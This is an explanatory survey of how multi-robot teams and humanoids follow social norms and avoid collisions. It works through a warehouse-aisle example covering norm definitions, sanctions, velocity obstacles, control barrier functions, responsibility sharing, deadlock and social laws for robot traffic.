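# Social norms for robot teams and for humanoids working with people: avoiding harm and enforcing the rules

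## What is a norm for a robot?

A social norm for a robot is a standard of conduct that the people and machines around it share and hold it to, such as keeping right in a corridor or staying out of the space between two people who are talking. Robots that deliver food, patrol buildings or carry stock among workers need such standards all day, while a robot behind a factory fence has little use for them. *ACME* (2026), a dataset on how robots move among people of different cultures, contrasts conventional navigation, which is mostly about reaching a goal without a collision, with social navigation, which is about complying with norms that people in shared spaces follow without stating them.

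Take one aisle in a warehouse, just wide enough for two vehicles to pass. Two wheeled carriers enter it from opposite ends, each with a crate for a different packing bench. Halfway along stands a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body plan, which lifts boxes off the shelves and hands them to a human worker. The three machines form a multi-robot team, since they share a space and each chooses some of its own actions. At the far end is a fire exit. The rules in play include these:

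- Carriers keep to the right when they meet.
- A carrier's speed stays below 1 metre per second within 3 metres of a person.
- No carrier drives between the humanoid and the worker during a handover.
- The humanoid holds on to a box until the worker has gripped it.
- Nothing stands in front of the fire exit.
- Each crate reaches its bench within ten minutes.

### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is a shared standard of permitted behaviour that others uphold by responding to violations. The rule about driving through a handover is an example. A carrier could fit through the gap and would save several seconds, but the worker would shout or complain to the shift supervisor. Such a response is a sanction, a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) counts everything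 from imprisonment to frowns and gossip as sanctioning.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. Its simulated newcomer moves about a grid of cells, laid out as a café or a shop, and receives the reward R = R_task − λω at each step. R_task is what the step contributes to the newcomer's errand, ω is 1 if the step broke the community's norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The newcomer can still take the forbidden step, and can finish its errand without ever obeying the norm, so it cannot work out which steps are permitted from which steps are possible.

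Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition. For Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Sanctions often result, but a norm can exist in a community that has never needed them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead defines normative behaviour through conventional patterns of sanctioning. The difference matters for how robots learn norms. If everyone in a warehouse respects handovers, there are no reprimands to observe, and a robot that learned only from reprimands would miss the norm. A robot that learned only from what people usually do would mistake habits for rules. In Malle and colleagues'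 example, plenty of people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do so, whereas people do demand that others queue for coffee.

The speed cap, by contrast, is a safety limit, which is a bound on speed, force or distance that engineers set. It applies whether or not anyone expects it to, so it protects the worker even if she has never heard of it. Limits on a humanoid's contact force are also safety limits.

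Keeping right is a convention, a norm that solves a coordination problem in one of several equally good ways. Keeping left would serve the carriers just as well if both did it. If they choose differently, they meet head-on, and if each then waits for the other, they are in deadlock, a state in which no robot can move. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), a volume on software agents that work under norms, gives driving on the left in Britain as the standard example and notes that conventions often carry little or no sanction.

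The ten-minute delivery is a goal, which is a result that the robot's planner, the part of its software that chooses a sequence of actions, tries to bring about. Nobody else has to share the goal. An agent can achieve a goal while violating a norm, so *NormAct* (2026), a test for AI agents in simulated surroundings, scores the two separately. One of its four possible outcomes is "goal achieved but norm violated". In one task, the agent can meet the goal by fetching a ball and still fail, because the norm was to stay out of the bedroom and take nothing.

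A law is a rule that an authority makes, writes down, publishes and enforces through courts. Fire codes commonly require clear exits, so the rule about the fire exit is a law, and it is also a norm wherever colleagues object to a blocked door. A rule can move from one category to another. British drivers kept left by custom before Parliament required it. For a robot's designer, the distinguishing feature of laws is that they are stated in words. Leibo and colleagues contrast explicit norms of this sort with implicit ones such as conversational distance, which people enforce on each other without being able to state the rule.

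Norms also come in different types. An obligation requires an action (the humanoid must hold the box until the worker has gripped it), a prohibition rules one out (no carrier may enter the gap during a handover), and a permission leaves the choice open (a carrier may use the left side when a fallen pallet blocks the right). Malle and colleagues connect each type to planning. An obligation creates a goal, a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if a step or outcome along the way is prohibited, and a permission lets the robot keep its current goal. They also use a scale from 0 for prohibited through 0.5 for optional to 1 for prescribed, which leaves room for conduct that people merely frown upon. They tie every norm to a context. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms that people named belonged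 to only one scene. The work was preliminary, but if the figure is roughly right, a robot cannot assume that the norms it follows in the aisle also apply in the canteen.

### Collision, harm and personal space

Harm is injury, distress or damage to people or property. Collision is one cause of harm and by far the most studied in robotics, but contact and harm are different things. When the humanoid passes a box to the worker, their hands may touch and the box transmits force between them, without harming anyone. A carrier that stops in front of the fire exit touches nobody, but it could kill people if there is a fire.

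*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also counts psychological harm, such as stress, under safety. It would have a robot refrain from using a dangerous cutting tool while people are present, whereas a collision rule alone would stop the tool only on contact. Safety is one of seven categories in its scheme, alongside others such as privacy, politeness and cooperation. *RobotEQ* (2026) is similarly broad. Its guidance document for a teaching-assistant robot has nine sections, including safety protocols, emotional awareness, and "privacy and dignity". A language model drafted that document and experts revised it, so it is evidence of what specialists think robots should attend to, but much weaker evidence of what bystanders mind.

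Personal space is the distance around a person within which an approach feels intrusive. Its study is called proxemics, and roboticists usually start from the zones that Edward Hall described around the human body. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), which presents a method for steering robots among pedestrians, personal space is the social norm that researchers model most, ahead of passing on a consistent side, keeping out of groups and moving in a way that others can read. Rezaei and colleagues describe the distance as depending on culture and situation. No fixed radius would work in the aisle, for example, because the humanoid has to come within arm's reach of the worker to hand her a box, while a carrier that passes equally close behind her back is intruding.

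### Preventing violations and responding to them

Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish two basic ways to uphold a norm. Preventive control aims to make violations impossible, while detective control involves detecting violations and responding to them. They illustrate the difference with public transport. A metro station has a barrier that opens only for a valid ticket, whereas on many trains anyone can board and an inspector fines those who have not paid.

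In the aisle, a safety filter could prevent violations. This software checks each intended action and replaces any that would break a constraint. A carrier about to enter the handover gap would brake instead. If a carrier still broke the norm, the response could be a log entry, a lower place in the queue for the aisle, or removal from the floor.

Prevention is the obvious choice for many prohibitions on machines, but obligations are much harder to build into the surroundings, because a barrier can keep an agent out of a place but cannot make it do something. Designers usually give people an incentive to meet an obligation. They can program the obligation into their own robots, but not into a visiting carrier robot from another supplier. Barriers can also fail, as when people jump over ticket gates. Andrighetto and colleagues object to specifications that simply rule out illegal behaviour,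 because these give no instructions for what to do when it occurs anyway. They also hold that where violation is inconceivable, the word "norm" serves no purpose.

Responding after a violation also has weaknesses. Someone has to detect the violation, and monitors miss some. The sanction must be neither too mild nor too harsh. Fines can even increase violations by removing the moral reason to comply, though this is more likely to affect the companies that run robots than the robots themselves. And a shout from the worker doesn't deter a carrier unless its software treats the shout as a penalty, which is the function of λ in the simulation by Li and colleagues.

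### What a body changes

Much of the theory above grew up around software agents, and several of its assumptions fail on a warehouse floor.

A moving robot cannot comply with a norm instantly. A carrier travelling at speed v, with a delay t before its brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. With half a second's delay and braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second. So a carrier moving at 2 metres per second that notices a handover 2 metres ahead will break the norm, however well its software represents the norm. To comply, it has to choose a suitable speed well before the norm applies. A dynamically stable humanoid can stay upright only while its power and control are working, so cutting the power, which would stop a carrier, may make the humanoid fall on the worker.

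Robots also see only part of the scene, whereas the newcomer in *NormGym* observes every agent's position, every action and every sanction. A carrier's cameras cannot see through shelving, so the carrier may enter a handover when a rack hides the worker's arm. Robots can also do damage that nobody can reverse, such as crushing someone's foot, whereas an administrator can often restore a deleted file. Sanctions cannot undo such injuries, which is the strongest reason to prefer prevention wherever bodily injury is at stake.

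Finally, robots move continuously, so a violation may have no clear starting point. On a grid, a step either enters the forbidden cell or does not. But a carrier in the aisle may pass the worker at 1.2, 1.1 or 1.0 metres, with a measurement error of some centimetres, and no one can say at which distance the pass becomes rude. Test designers still have to choose a threshold. In one *NormAct* task, the agent must speak to a person from less than 300 distance units away, so 299 passes and 301 fails. One alternative is to penalise violations by degree. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives larger penalties for breaking stronger norms and for longer violations. A carrier that enters the corner of the handover gap for half a second would then incur a much smaller penalty than one that parks in it.

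### Does a robot need norms at all?

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, claim that robots that act as collaborators or social partners must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, explained his reasons for a general audience in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). He grants that safety features, such as an iron that switches itself off, are a simple form of machine morality. But human behaviour varies too much for anyone to program every response to it in advance, so a robot that works closely with people has to make decisions of its own, and norms guide those decisions. Norms also make people more predictable to the robot. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, restates the position using the example of a voice assistant that does not understand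 why it should not announce the weather to someone who is asleep.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues against giving robots moral competence. Lawn mowers, lifts and ovens can all injure people, and the remedy has always been a safety feature, such as a blade guard or a lift door sensor, or a restriction on where people use the machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the potential for harm were enough to require moral competence, ordinary household appliances would need it too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also warn that calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them.

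The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to machines that reason morally, and a carrier needs no moral reasoning to keep right. Their remedies solve much of the problem in the aisle. A no-stopping zone on the carriers' map protects the fire exit, and the speed cap protects the worker. But safety limits don't determine which of several equally safe options to take. Two carriers can respect every limit on speed and distance and still block each other, because no such limit specifies whether to pass on the right or the left. They need a convention, but the designer can supply it in advance, which requires much less than the capacity to learn norms that Malle has in mind.

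How much a robot must learn for itself therefore depends on how far its owners can keep its surroundings fixed. Malle partly concedes this, writing that robots of the near future will have specific roles in limited contexts and so will each need fewer norms. In a closed warehouse with one fleet and trained staff, written rules and safety limits may well be enough. They will not be enough in a hospital corridor or a shop, where the norms are local and mostly unwritten. Models are also still poor at learning such norms. The best language model that Li and colleagues tested finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of trials, and the models learned mainly from sanctions on their own conduct and hardly at all from watching others. Learning from sanctions does little harm on a grid, but a robot in the aisle would have to drive through the handover to learn that it should not.

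## How do robots agree not to collide?

Designers can fully specify the rule "do not collide" before any robot moves, so robots don't have to learn it by colliding. Designers write the rule in mathematics because a robot's controller has to use it to choose a speed and direction many times a second. There are two main versions. Velocity obstacles divide a robot's possible velocities into those that lead to a collision and those that don't. Control barrier functions limit how fast two robots may approach each other, and the limit falls as they get closer. Both also need a rule for how much of the avoiding each robot does. That rule works like a norm because it protects a robot only if its neighbour follows it too.

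### Velocities that lead to a crash

Suppose the two carriers head straight for each other down the middle of the aisle, each at 1 metre per second, with 4 metres between their centres. Treat each carrier as a disc of radius 0.4 metres, so that they touch when their centres are D = 0.8 metres apart. Whether they crash depends on their relative velocity v, which is the first carrier's velocity minus the second's. If p is the position of the second carrier as seen from the first, the velocity obstacle is the set

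VO = { v : |p − vt| < D for some time t between 0 and τ }

where τ is the number of seconds that the robot looks ahead. On a diagram this set is a cone that opens towards the other carrier. Its tip is missing, because a very slow approach does not end in a crash within τ seconds. At 4 metres, the edges of the cone lie about 11.5 degrees either side of the centre line (the angle whose sine is 0.8/4).

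Here the relative velocity is 2 metres per second along the centre line, so the carriers are on course to crash. With τ at 4 seconds, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the cone is 2 × 0.8/4 = 0.4 metres per second. This change is perpendicular to the cone's nearest edge, so it is almost entirely sideways. The geometry does not determine which carrier makes the change. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a method from Jur van den Berg and colleagues, adds a norm that each robot makes half. Each carrier therefore moves sideways at about 0.2 metres per second and slows by 0.04, and the two just clear each other. In practice, designers make D larger than the bodies require, to leave some room.

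The norm sets a minimum and leaves the rest to the robot. Write u for the smallest change and n for a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The first carrier, with velocity v₁, may choose any new velocity w for which

(w − v₁ − u/2) · n ≥ 0

which means that it moves out of the cone by at least half of u. The second carrier follows the mirror image of this rule, and the two halves together add up to at least u. A carrier with several neighbours has one such inequality for each, and it picks the velocity that satisfies all of them and lies closest to the one it wanted.

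If each carrier plans as if the other will not react, each makes the whole course change needed to avoid a collision, and together they swerve twice as far as necessary. On the next cycle, each detects that its old course is clear, returns to it and meets the other head-on again, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. Having each carrier make half the change stops this repetition, but in a perfectly head-on approach, left and right are equally short ways out. If one carrier goes to its own right and the other to its own left, they move towards the same shelf and are still on course to crash, which the convention of keeping right prevents.

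If the second carrier makes no change, the first one's half of the change shifts the relative velocity by only 0.2 metres per second, which leaves it inside the cone. The first carrier recalculates several times a second and makes half of the remaining change each time, so it may still avoid a collision, but this is no longer guaranteed. The method also predicts collisions by assuming that velocities stay constant. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, object that this assumption severely limits a robot's options. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, add that the guarantee applies only to velocities and only within the time window. The guarantee does not cover a heavy carrier that needs a second to reach its new velocity.

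### A cap on the speed of approach

A control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the robots are safe and negative when they are not. For two robots at distance d, a simple choice is h = d² − D², where D is the minimum safe distance. The robots must keep h from falling below zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set if and only if h is not decreasing at the set's boundary. On its own this is little use to a carrier, which could drive at full speed until the gap was 0.8 metres and would then have to stop in no time at all. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere. That is safe but too strict, since the carriers could then never approach each other. The modern condition lies between these two:

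dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive number α. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the limit on how fast it may fall approaches zero as h does.

The proof that h stays positive starts with the derivative of h × e^(αt), which is e^(αt) × (dh/dt + αh). The condition keeps dh/dt + αh at zero or above, so h × e^(αt) never drops below its starting value, h(0). Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt), and if h starts above zero, it stays above zero.

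For the carriers, dh/dt is 2d times the rate at which d changes. If c is the closing speed, the condition becomes

c ≤ α(d² − D²) / 2d

With D = 0.8 metres and α = 1 per second, this gives the following caps.

| Distance between centres | Highest closing speed | Equal share for each carrier | If one carrier holds 1 m/s, the other must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.92 m/s | 0.96 m/s | go no faster than 0.92 m/s |
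| 3 m | 1.39 m/s | 0.70 m/s | go no faster than 0.39 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.84 m/s | 0.42 m/s | back away at 0.16 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s | back away at 0.82 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | back away at 1 m/s |

The cap first affects the carriers when they are about 4.15 metres apart, where it equals their closing speed of 2 metres per second. If they drive as fast as it allows from 4 metres apart, the gap is 2.51 metres after one second, 1.65 after two and 0.86 after five, and it never reaches 0.8. The carriers also never pass each other, because the smallest correction to a head-on approach is to slow down, so some other rule has to break the deadlock.

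Engineers usually put the condition into a safety filter, which picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality for every pair of robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, describe such a filter at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where outside researchers upload programs to a swarm of small wheeled robots. It uses the same h as the example above and updates about 20 times a second. The filter leaves a researcher's program unaltered until a collision is imminent. Because the robots run around the clock, even a small probability of collision becomes a near-certainty over time, as it does in a warehouse, so Pickem and colleagues wanted a proof of safety rather than just a low crash rate.

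### The assumption about the other robot

The last column of the table shows that the guarantee depends on both carriers slowing down. At 2 metres the cap on closing speed is 0.84 metres per second, so a carrier doing its equal share drives at 0.42. If the other keeps going at 1 metre per second, the first would have to reverse at 0.16 to keep the pair within the cap, but its half of the rule doesn't tell it to. If it follows only its half, the two start closing at 1.42 metres per second, and the second carrier hits the first about a second later, when the first has slowed almost to a standstill.

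The mathematics is sound, but the proof covers only pairs of robots that both follow the rule. Kim and colleagues state that their safety theorem requires all robots to start in a safe state, all to enforce their shares at the same time, and each to always be able to find a command that satisfies its constraints. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in most existing decentralised methods, too, each robot adjusts its own motion while assuming that its neighbours behave similarly.

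*Can I join you?* (2026), a method for moving a group of humanoids around obstacles, includes a case where the assumption fails, because a human operator drives one of the robots remotely and the filter can correct only the others. The operator may move in ways the calculation does not allow for, so in this case the filter counts as a safety intervention, not a guarantee that the robots won't collide.

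A cautious designer could have each robot prepare for the worst its neighbours might do instead of assuming they will cooperate. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, robots that treated every neighbour as a worst-case moving obstacle reached their goals less than 5% of the time in teams of 20 and 30, and most of them froze. When robots shared responsibility for avoiding collisions, 89.6% reached their goals in teams of 30. Robots in a crowded team therefore need to expect cooperation in order to move, but this also leaves them vulnerable to a robot that is faulty or programmed to ignore the rules.

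### Unequal shares

An equal split suits robots that can brake and steer equally well. But a laden carrier may need three times as far to stop as an empty one, and a machine that steers like a car cannot move sideways. Wang and colleagues proposed dividing the task in proportion to each robot's acceleration limit. Under this rule, a laden carrier that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared would take a quarter of the task, and an empty one that brakes at 1.5 would take three quarters. At 2 metres, the empty carrier could then contribute 0.63 of the permitted 0.84 metres per second and the laden one 0.21. Once the pair has to brake, the empty carrier does three quarters of the braking. Each robot needs to know roughly how hard its neighbour can brake, so Wang and colleagues also had robots estimate their neighbours' limits from the motion they could observe.

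Kim and colleagues extended the division to robots that differ in how they can move as well as how hard they can brake. Their teams mixed five types, from a robot that can slide in any direction to a car-like one that can only go forwards. If one robot's share of the avoidance is s, the other's is 1 − s. At each moment the method calculates how strongly each robot could accelerate away from the other, which gives the range of s that both can deliver. Within that range, it favours the division that least disturbs their progress. Sometimes the two robots together cannot accelerate apart strongly enough, so the range is empty and no division helps.

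In their simulations with 30 robots, a robot had no command that satisfied its constraints in 3.48% of control steps with equal shares and 1.92% with adjusted shares. Nearly all of the improvement was among the clumsiest robots. The rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62% for the forward-only type but hardly changed for the nimble types. Robots still came closer than the required distance, on average about five times per trial and by only 1.8 centimetres.

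Other proposals make one robot fully responsible for resolving a conflict. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems* uses yes-or-no variables to decide which robots must act, so that the best-placed robot resolves the conflict. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has the robots decide by auction which one is responsible, but this has so far been tested only in simulation.

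Both robots have to use the same division, whatever it is. Suppose the laden carrier does a quarter of the avoiding, and the empty one comes from another supplier whose software always does half. Both carriers follow their own rules, but a quarter of the necessary avoidance is missing. A designer can fix this for robots by publishing the rule, but nobody can assign a share to the worker, so a robot among people has to estimate it. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) uses how people behave around each other to estimate how much each of them contributes to avoiding a collision.

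### Brakes, delay and sensors

The worked example also assumes that a carrier can change its velocity instantly. If it can, standing still always satisfies the constraint between two robots, as Pickem and colleagues point out, so a safe command always exists. Real carriers have momentum and cannot stop instantly. With α at 4 per second instead of 1, the constraint would not restrict two carriers approaching each other at 1 metre per second each until they were 1.44 metres apart. If each brakes at 1 metre per second squared, each needs half a metre to stop, so they have to start braking at 1.8 metres at the latest. The carriers crash even though the inequality is correct, because they cannot brake as hard as it requires. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to check that a proposed h is a barrier function when a robot's control inputs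 have tight limits.

One remedy is to put the braking distance into h. Wang and colleagues use

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − c

where a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' braking limits and c is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop at distance D if both brake fully. With the carriers' brakes it is 2 metres per second at 1.8 metres, which matches the stopping distance above. Another remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice. Kim and colleagues define ψ = dh/dt + λ₁h, which stays positive as long as the ordinary condition holds with some margin, and then require dψ/dt ≥ −λ₂ψ. This second condition involves acceleration, which motors and brakes can control directly. It brings the closing speed down smoothly before the robots reach the boundary.

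Delay has a similar effect to weak brakes. If a carrier's distance reading is half a second old, two carriers closing at 2 metres per second are a metre nearer than the reading shows. The filter would start to act at a reading of 4.15 metres, when the true distance was 3.15 metres and the cap for that distance was already down to 1.47 metres per second. Even without delay, the filter acts only at each update. At 20 updates a second, the same carriers close by 10 centimetres between commands, and a guarantee that holds at each update does not necessarily hold between updates.

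Sensing error matters most at close range. If the sensors overstate the distance by 10 centimetres, the cap at a true distance of 2 metres rises from 0.84 to 0.90 metres per second, which is harmless. But the carriers also keep moving slowly towards each other until the reading is 0.8 metres, when the true distance is 0.7. A designer who expects an error of that size has to set D at 0.9 metres to keep them 0.8 metres apart.

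As Ames and colleagues explain, the condition also pushes the system back towards safety if noise has driven h below zero. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) claims only that systems under disturbance stay within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. If the original boundary was the surface of someone's leg, even a slight enlargement could let the robot hit it, so D has to include the margin from the start. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) instead restates the constraints as probabilities.

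Small violations of this kind occur on real robots. *CN-CBF* (2026) reports a test in which a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian, although noisy measurements and an imperfect motion model made the barrier value dip slightly below zero. An added buffer zone prevented contact. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same dips on a delivery robot that did all its computing on board. With a learned filter, it completed all ten obstacle layouts, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The safety proof does not apply while the barrier value is negative, so the buffer protected the robot in those moments. Ten layouts are too few to establish a failure rate, and the paper describes the test as a demonstration.

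### When no command satisfies every constraint

The two carriers are again 2 metres apart, with one approaching at a constant 1 metre per second, but now the humanoid is 0.9 metres behind the other. To keep its distance from the oncoming carrier, the carrier in the middle has to reverse at 0.16 metres per second or more. To keep its distance from the humanoid under the same rule, it can reverse at no more than 0.09 metres per second. It can easily meet either requirement alone but not both, and shelves on both sides prevent it from moving out of the way. A standard filter reports only that it found no solution.

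*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) gives a way to diagnose such failures. For every possible weighting of the constraints, the method compares what the constraints require with what the motors can deliver. The smallest surplus is called the feasibility reserve, and a safe command exists if and only if the reserve is zero or more. In the example, weighting the two constraints equally cancels the middle carrier's motion and leaves a shortfall of about 0.07 metres per second. Raising α would help because it changes what the constraints require, but the carriers would then brake later and harder. Stronger motors would not help, because the constraints push in opposite directions along one line.

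The diagnosis also identifies which encounter caused the failure. In 94% of 52 simulated failures, relaxing the constraint for that encounter made the problem solvable again. Sah and Keshavan then used the reserve to choose the robots' shares, giving the robot in the tightest position as much slack as possible. In paired simulations, this cut the steps with no safe command from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160. The test covers only the current moment, so a positive reserve now does not ensure one a second later.

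Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, deal with the future directly. Each robot has a stopping manoeuvre that suits its brakes and steering. Before the robots execute a command, the filter simulates one step of it followed by everyone's stopping manoeuvre, and checks that every nearby pair stays far enough apart until both are at rest. If the check fails, the filter blends the command with the stopping manoeuvre:

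u = u_stop + k(u_wanted − u_stop)

It tries k = 1 first, works down to k = 0 (a full stop), and keeps the first value that passes. A full stop always passes because the robots could all have stopped safely one step earlier, so there is always a safe option.

All the robots in a cluster have to use the same k. When each robot chose its own in simulations with 30 robots, the choices were acceptable individually but failed in combination in 26 of 50 trials. Checking closing speed as well as distance also gives earlier warning of a breach. In runs without the filter, the median warning was 0.85 seconds with both checks, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 seconds with distance alone.

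In 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 and 30 robots, the filter allowed no violations of the required distance. Without it, the same barrier-based controller violated that distance in 86% of trials with 30 robots. A version that assumed the same braking for every type of robot did so in 28%. In the largest teams, 85.6% of robots arrived in time with the filter, compared with 90.2% without it. The safety result holds only if every pair can still stop safely when it first comes within range, and only if every robot runs the filter. The filter also treats a stopped robot as safe, which is true of a carrier but may not be true of a humanoid halfway through a step.

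### Tests on real teams

Hardware evidence is much more limited than simulation evidence. Kim and colleagues ran their stopping filter on five small wheeled robots, one for each way of moving, whose goals forced them all through the centre of the floor. All five arrived without contact when the filter was on, but there was a collision when it was off. The earlier test of unequal shares by Kim and colleagues used the same model of robot in a similar layout, and the more manoeuvrable robots made the wider detours, as intended. The speed limit in both tests was 0.3 metres per second. At the carriers' braking rate, a robot moving at that speed stops within 4.5 centimetres, compared with half a metre at 1 metre per second, so neither test put much strain on the brakes.

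*Passage-Focused Soft Coordination for Hierarchical Multi-Robot Navigation in Bottleneck Environments* (2026) tests a situation closer to the aisle, because its robots had to share doorways. Eight robots, each 20 centimetres across, completed 17 trials without a collision. This is encouraging, but so few trials are statistically compatible with a collision in as many as one trial in six. The ten trials in a layout of rooms took longest, averaging 23.86 seconds and 27.3 requests for a new route per trial. Each control cycle took about 66 milliseconds to compute, or about 15 cycles a second.

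The set-up also removed most of the difficulties described above. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and a single desktop computer did all the planning and control and sent the commands. No robot had to judge a neighbour's distance with its own sensors or guess how much the neighbour would do to avoid a collision. The aisle case that breaks the guarantee, in which a carrier keeps coming at 1 metre per second, never arose.

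## Who gives way when robots and people meet?

A robot that avoids collisions may still never reach its goal. Suppose both carriers now reach the same doorway at once, one from the left and one from the right. It is wide enough for only one of them, and each has a rule to wait while another vehicle is about to enter. Both wait, so they are in deadlock and neither crate gets to its bench. In livelock, robots keep moving but get no closer to their goals. For example, each carrier might back away on seeing the other, come forward once the doorway was clear, and meet the other there again.

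### Why identical robots get stuck

The carriers at the doorway face the same situation and follow the same rule, so they make the same decision. They either both wait and get stuck, or both go and crash or have to brake.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that collision avoidance with control barrier functions has this weakness. They count a robot as deadlocked when its planner still commands it to move but its safety filter outputs a speed of zero. In their simplest case, two robots face each other on a line, and each one's goal lies beyond the other robot. Like the carriers that met head-on in the aisle, they slow down without moving sideways and stay stuck near the minimum distance. The theorem holds for any strength of the two controllers, so strengthening one carrier's controller does not get either carrier past the other.

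Real robots are never perfectly aligned, and a small sideways nudge can free them from a deadlock. But Grover and colleagues warn that the deadlock may return. In one of their experiments, three small wheeled robots stayed stuck until somebody intervened.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for the places where robots most often get in each other's way, such as doorways, hallways and blind corners. In these places, two robots would occupy the same space for a while whichever of their preferred paths they took. A robot with an equally good route through a second door does not have this problem. The survey also describes a measure of symmetry, based on the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. The smaller the angle, the more symmetric the encounter and the more likely a deadlock.

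*LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a controller that checks this measure before every movement. If it predicts a deadlock, it changes the robot's speed as little as possible without changing its path. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) gives the timing. If both robots are a distance d from the doorway and the first has length l, the first must cover d + l in the time the second covers d. For carriers 0.8 metres long and 4 metres away, the first must be 1.2 times as fast. If it drives at 1 metre per second, the second only has to slow to 0.83, and neither has to stop. Settling the order early keeps this slowdown small. From 1 metre away, the second would have to slow to 0.56 metres per second.

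The robots still have to agree on which goes first. In the proof, the slightly faster robot speeds up. On a warehouse floor, a small error in measuring speed could lead each carrier to identify itself as the faster one.

### Traffic laws for robots

Designers can avoid many such disputes by settling the order in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a plan to put 100 or so mobile robots in a Stanford building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter. The paper proposes a social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey.

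In their model, m robots move on an n-by-n grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same point. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is more than 1. Robots receive new destinations at random times.

If the robots cannot sense each other, a crude law can still prevent collisions. Every robot keeps moving in single file along one fixed route that winds through the whole grid. But on an n-by-n grid, a robot may need about n² steps to reach its next destination, or about 10,000 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

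A better law works only if robots can sense a neighbour one point away. Under this law, a coarser grid of main roads divides the original grid into squares 2m points wide. Main roads are one-way, with rows alternating between right and left and columns between down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if there is a tie, the one travelling along a column goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the main roads. Inside a square, it queues along the lowest row, waits for a set period, and then crosses the square in a fixed number of steps. Because all the crossings are the same length, a robot that entered earlier is always closer to the far end, and a later one cannot run into it.

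Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents every collision. They also proved that a trip which would take a robot t steps on an empty grid takes at most

t + 2n + o(n)

steps, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. The proof requires that the number of robots grow no faster than the square root of n. On a large grid, a trip of n steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. Most of the delay is the waiting period, when a robot can switch off its motor, so on long trips it uses hardly any extra energy. If restarting is cheap, with c at about 1.5, the robots can skip the waiting period, and a trip then takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that better acceleration might be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

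Simpler laws can fail. If the law is "Give way to the robot on your right" and four carriers reach a crossroads together, all four wait because each has another on its right. The rule about arrival times avoids this because it always puts one robot ahead of the rest.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if a robot can get between any two important states, such as being at a shelf and being at a bench, whatever the other robots do within the law. The law must ban enough to make the other robots predictable while still letting each robot get where it needs to go. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from bans that conflict. For example, one part of a journey may be safe only if nobody turns left, while another requires a left turn.

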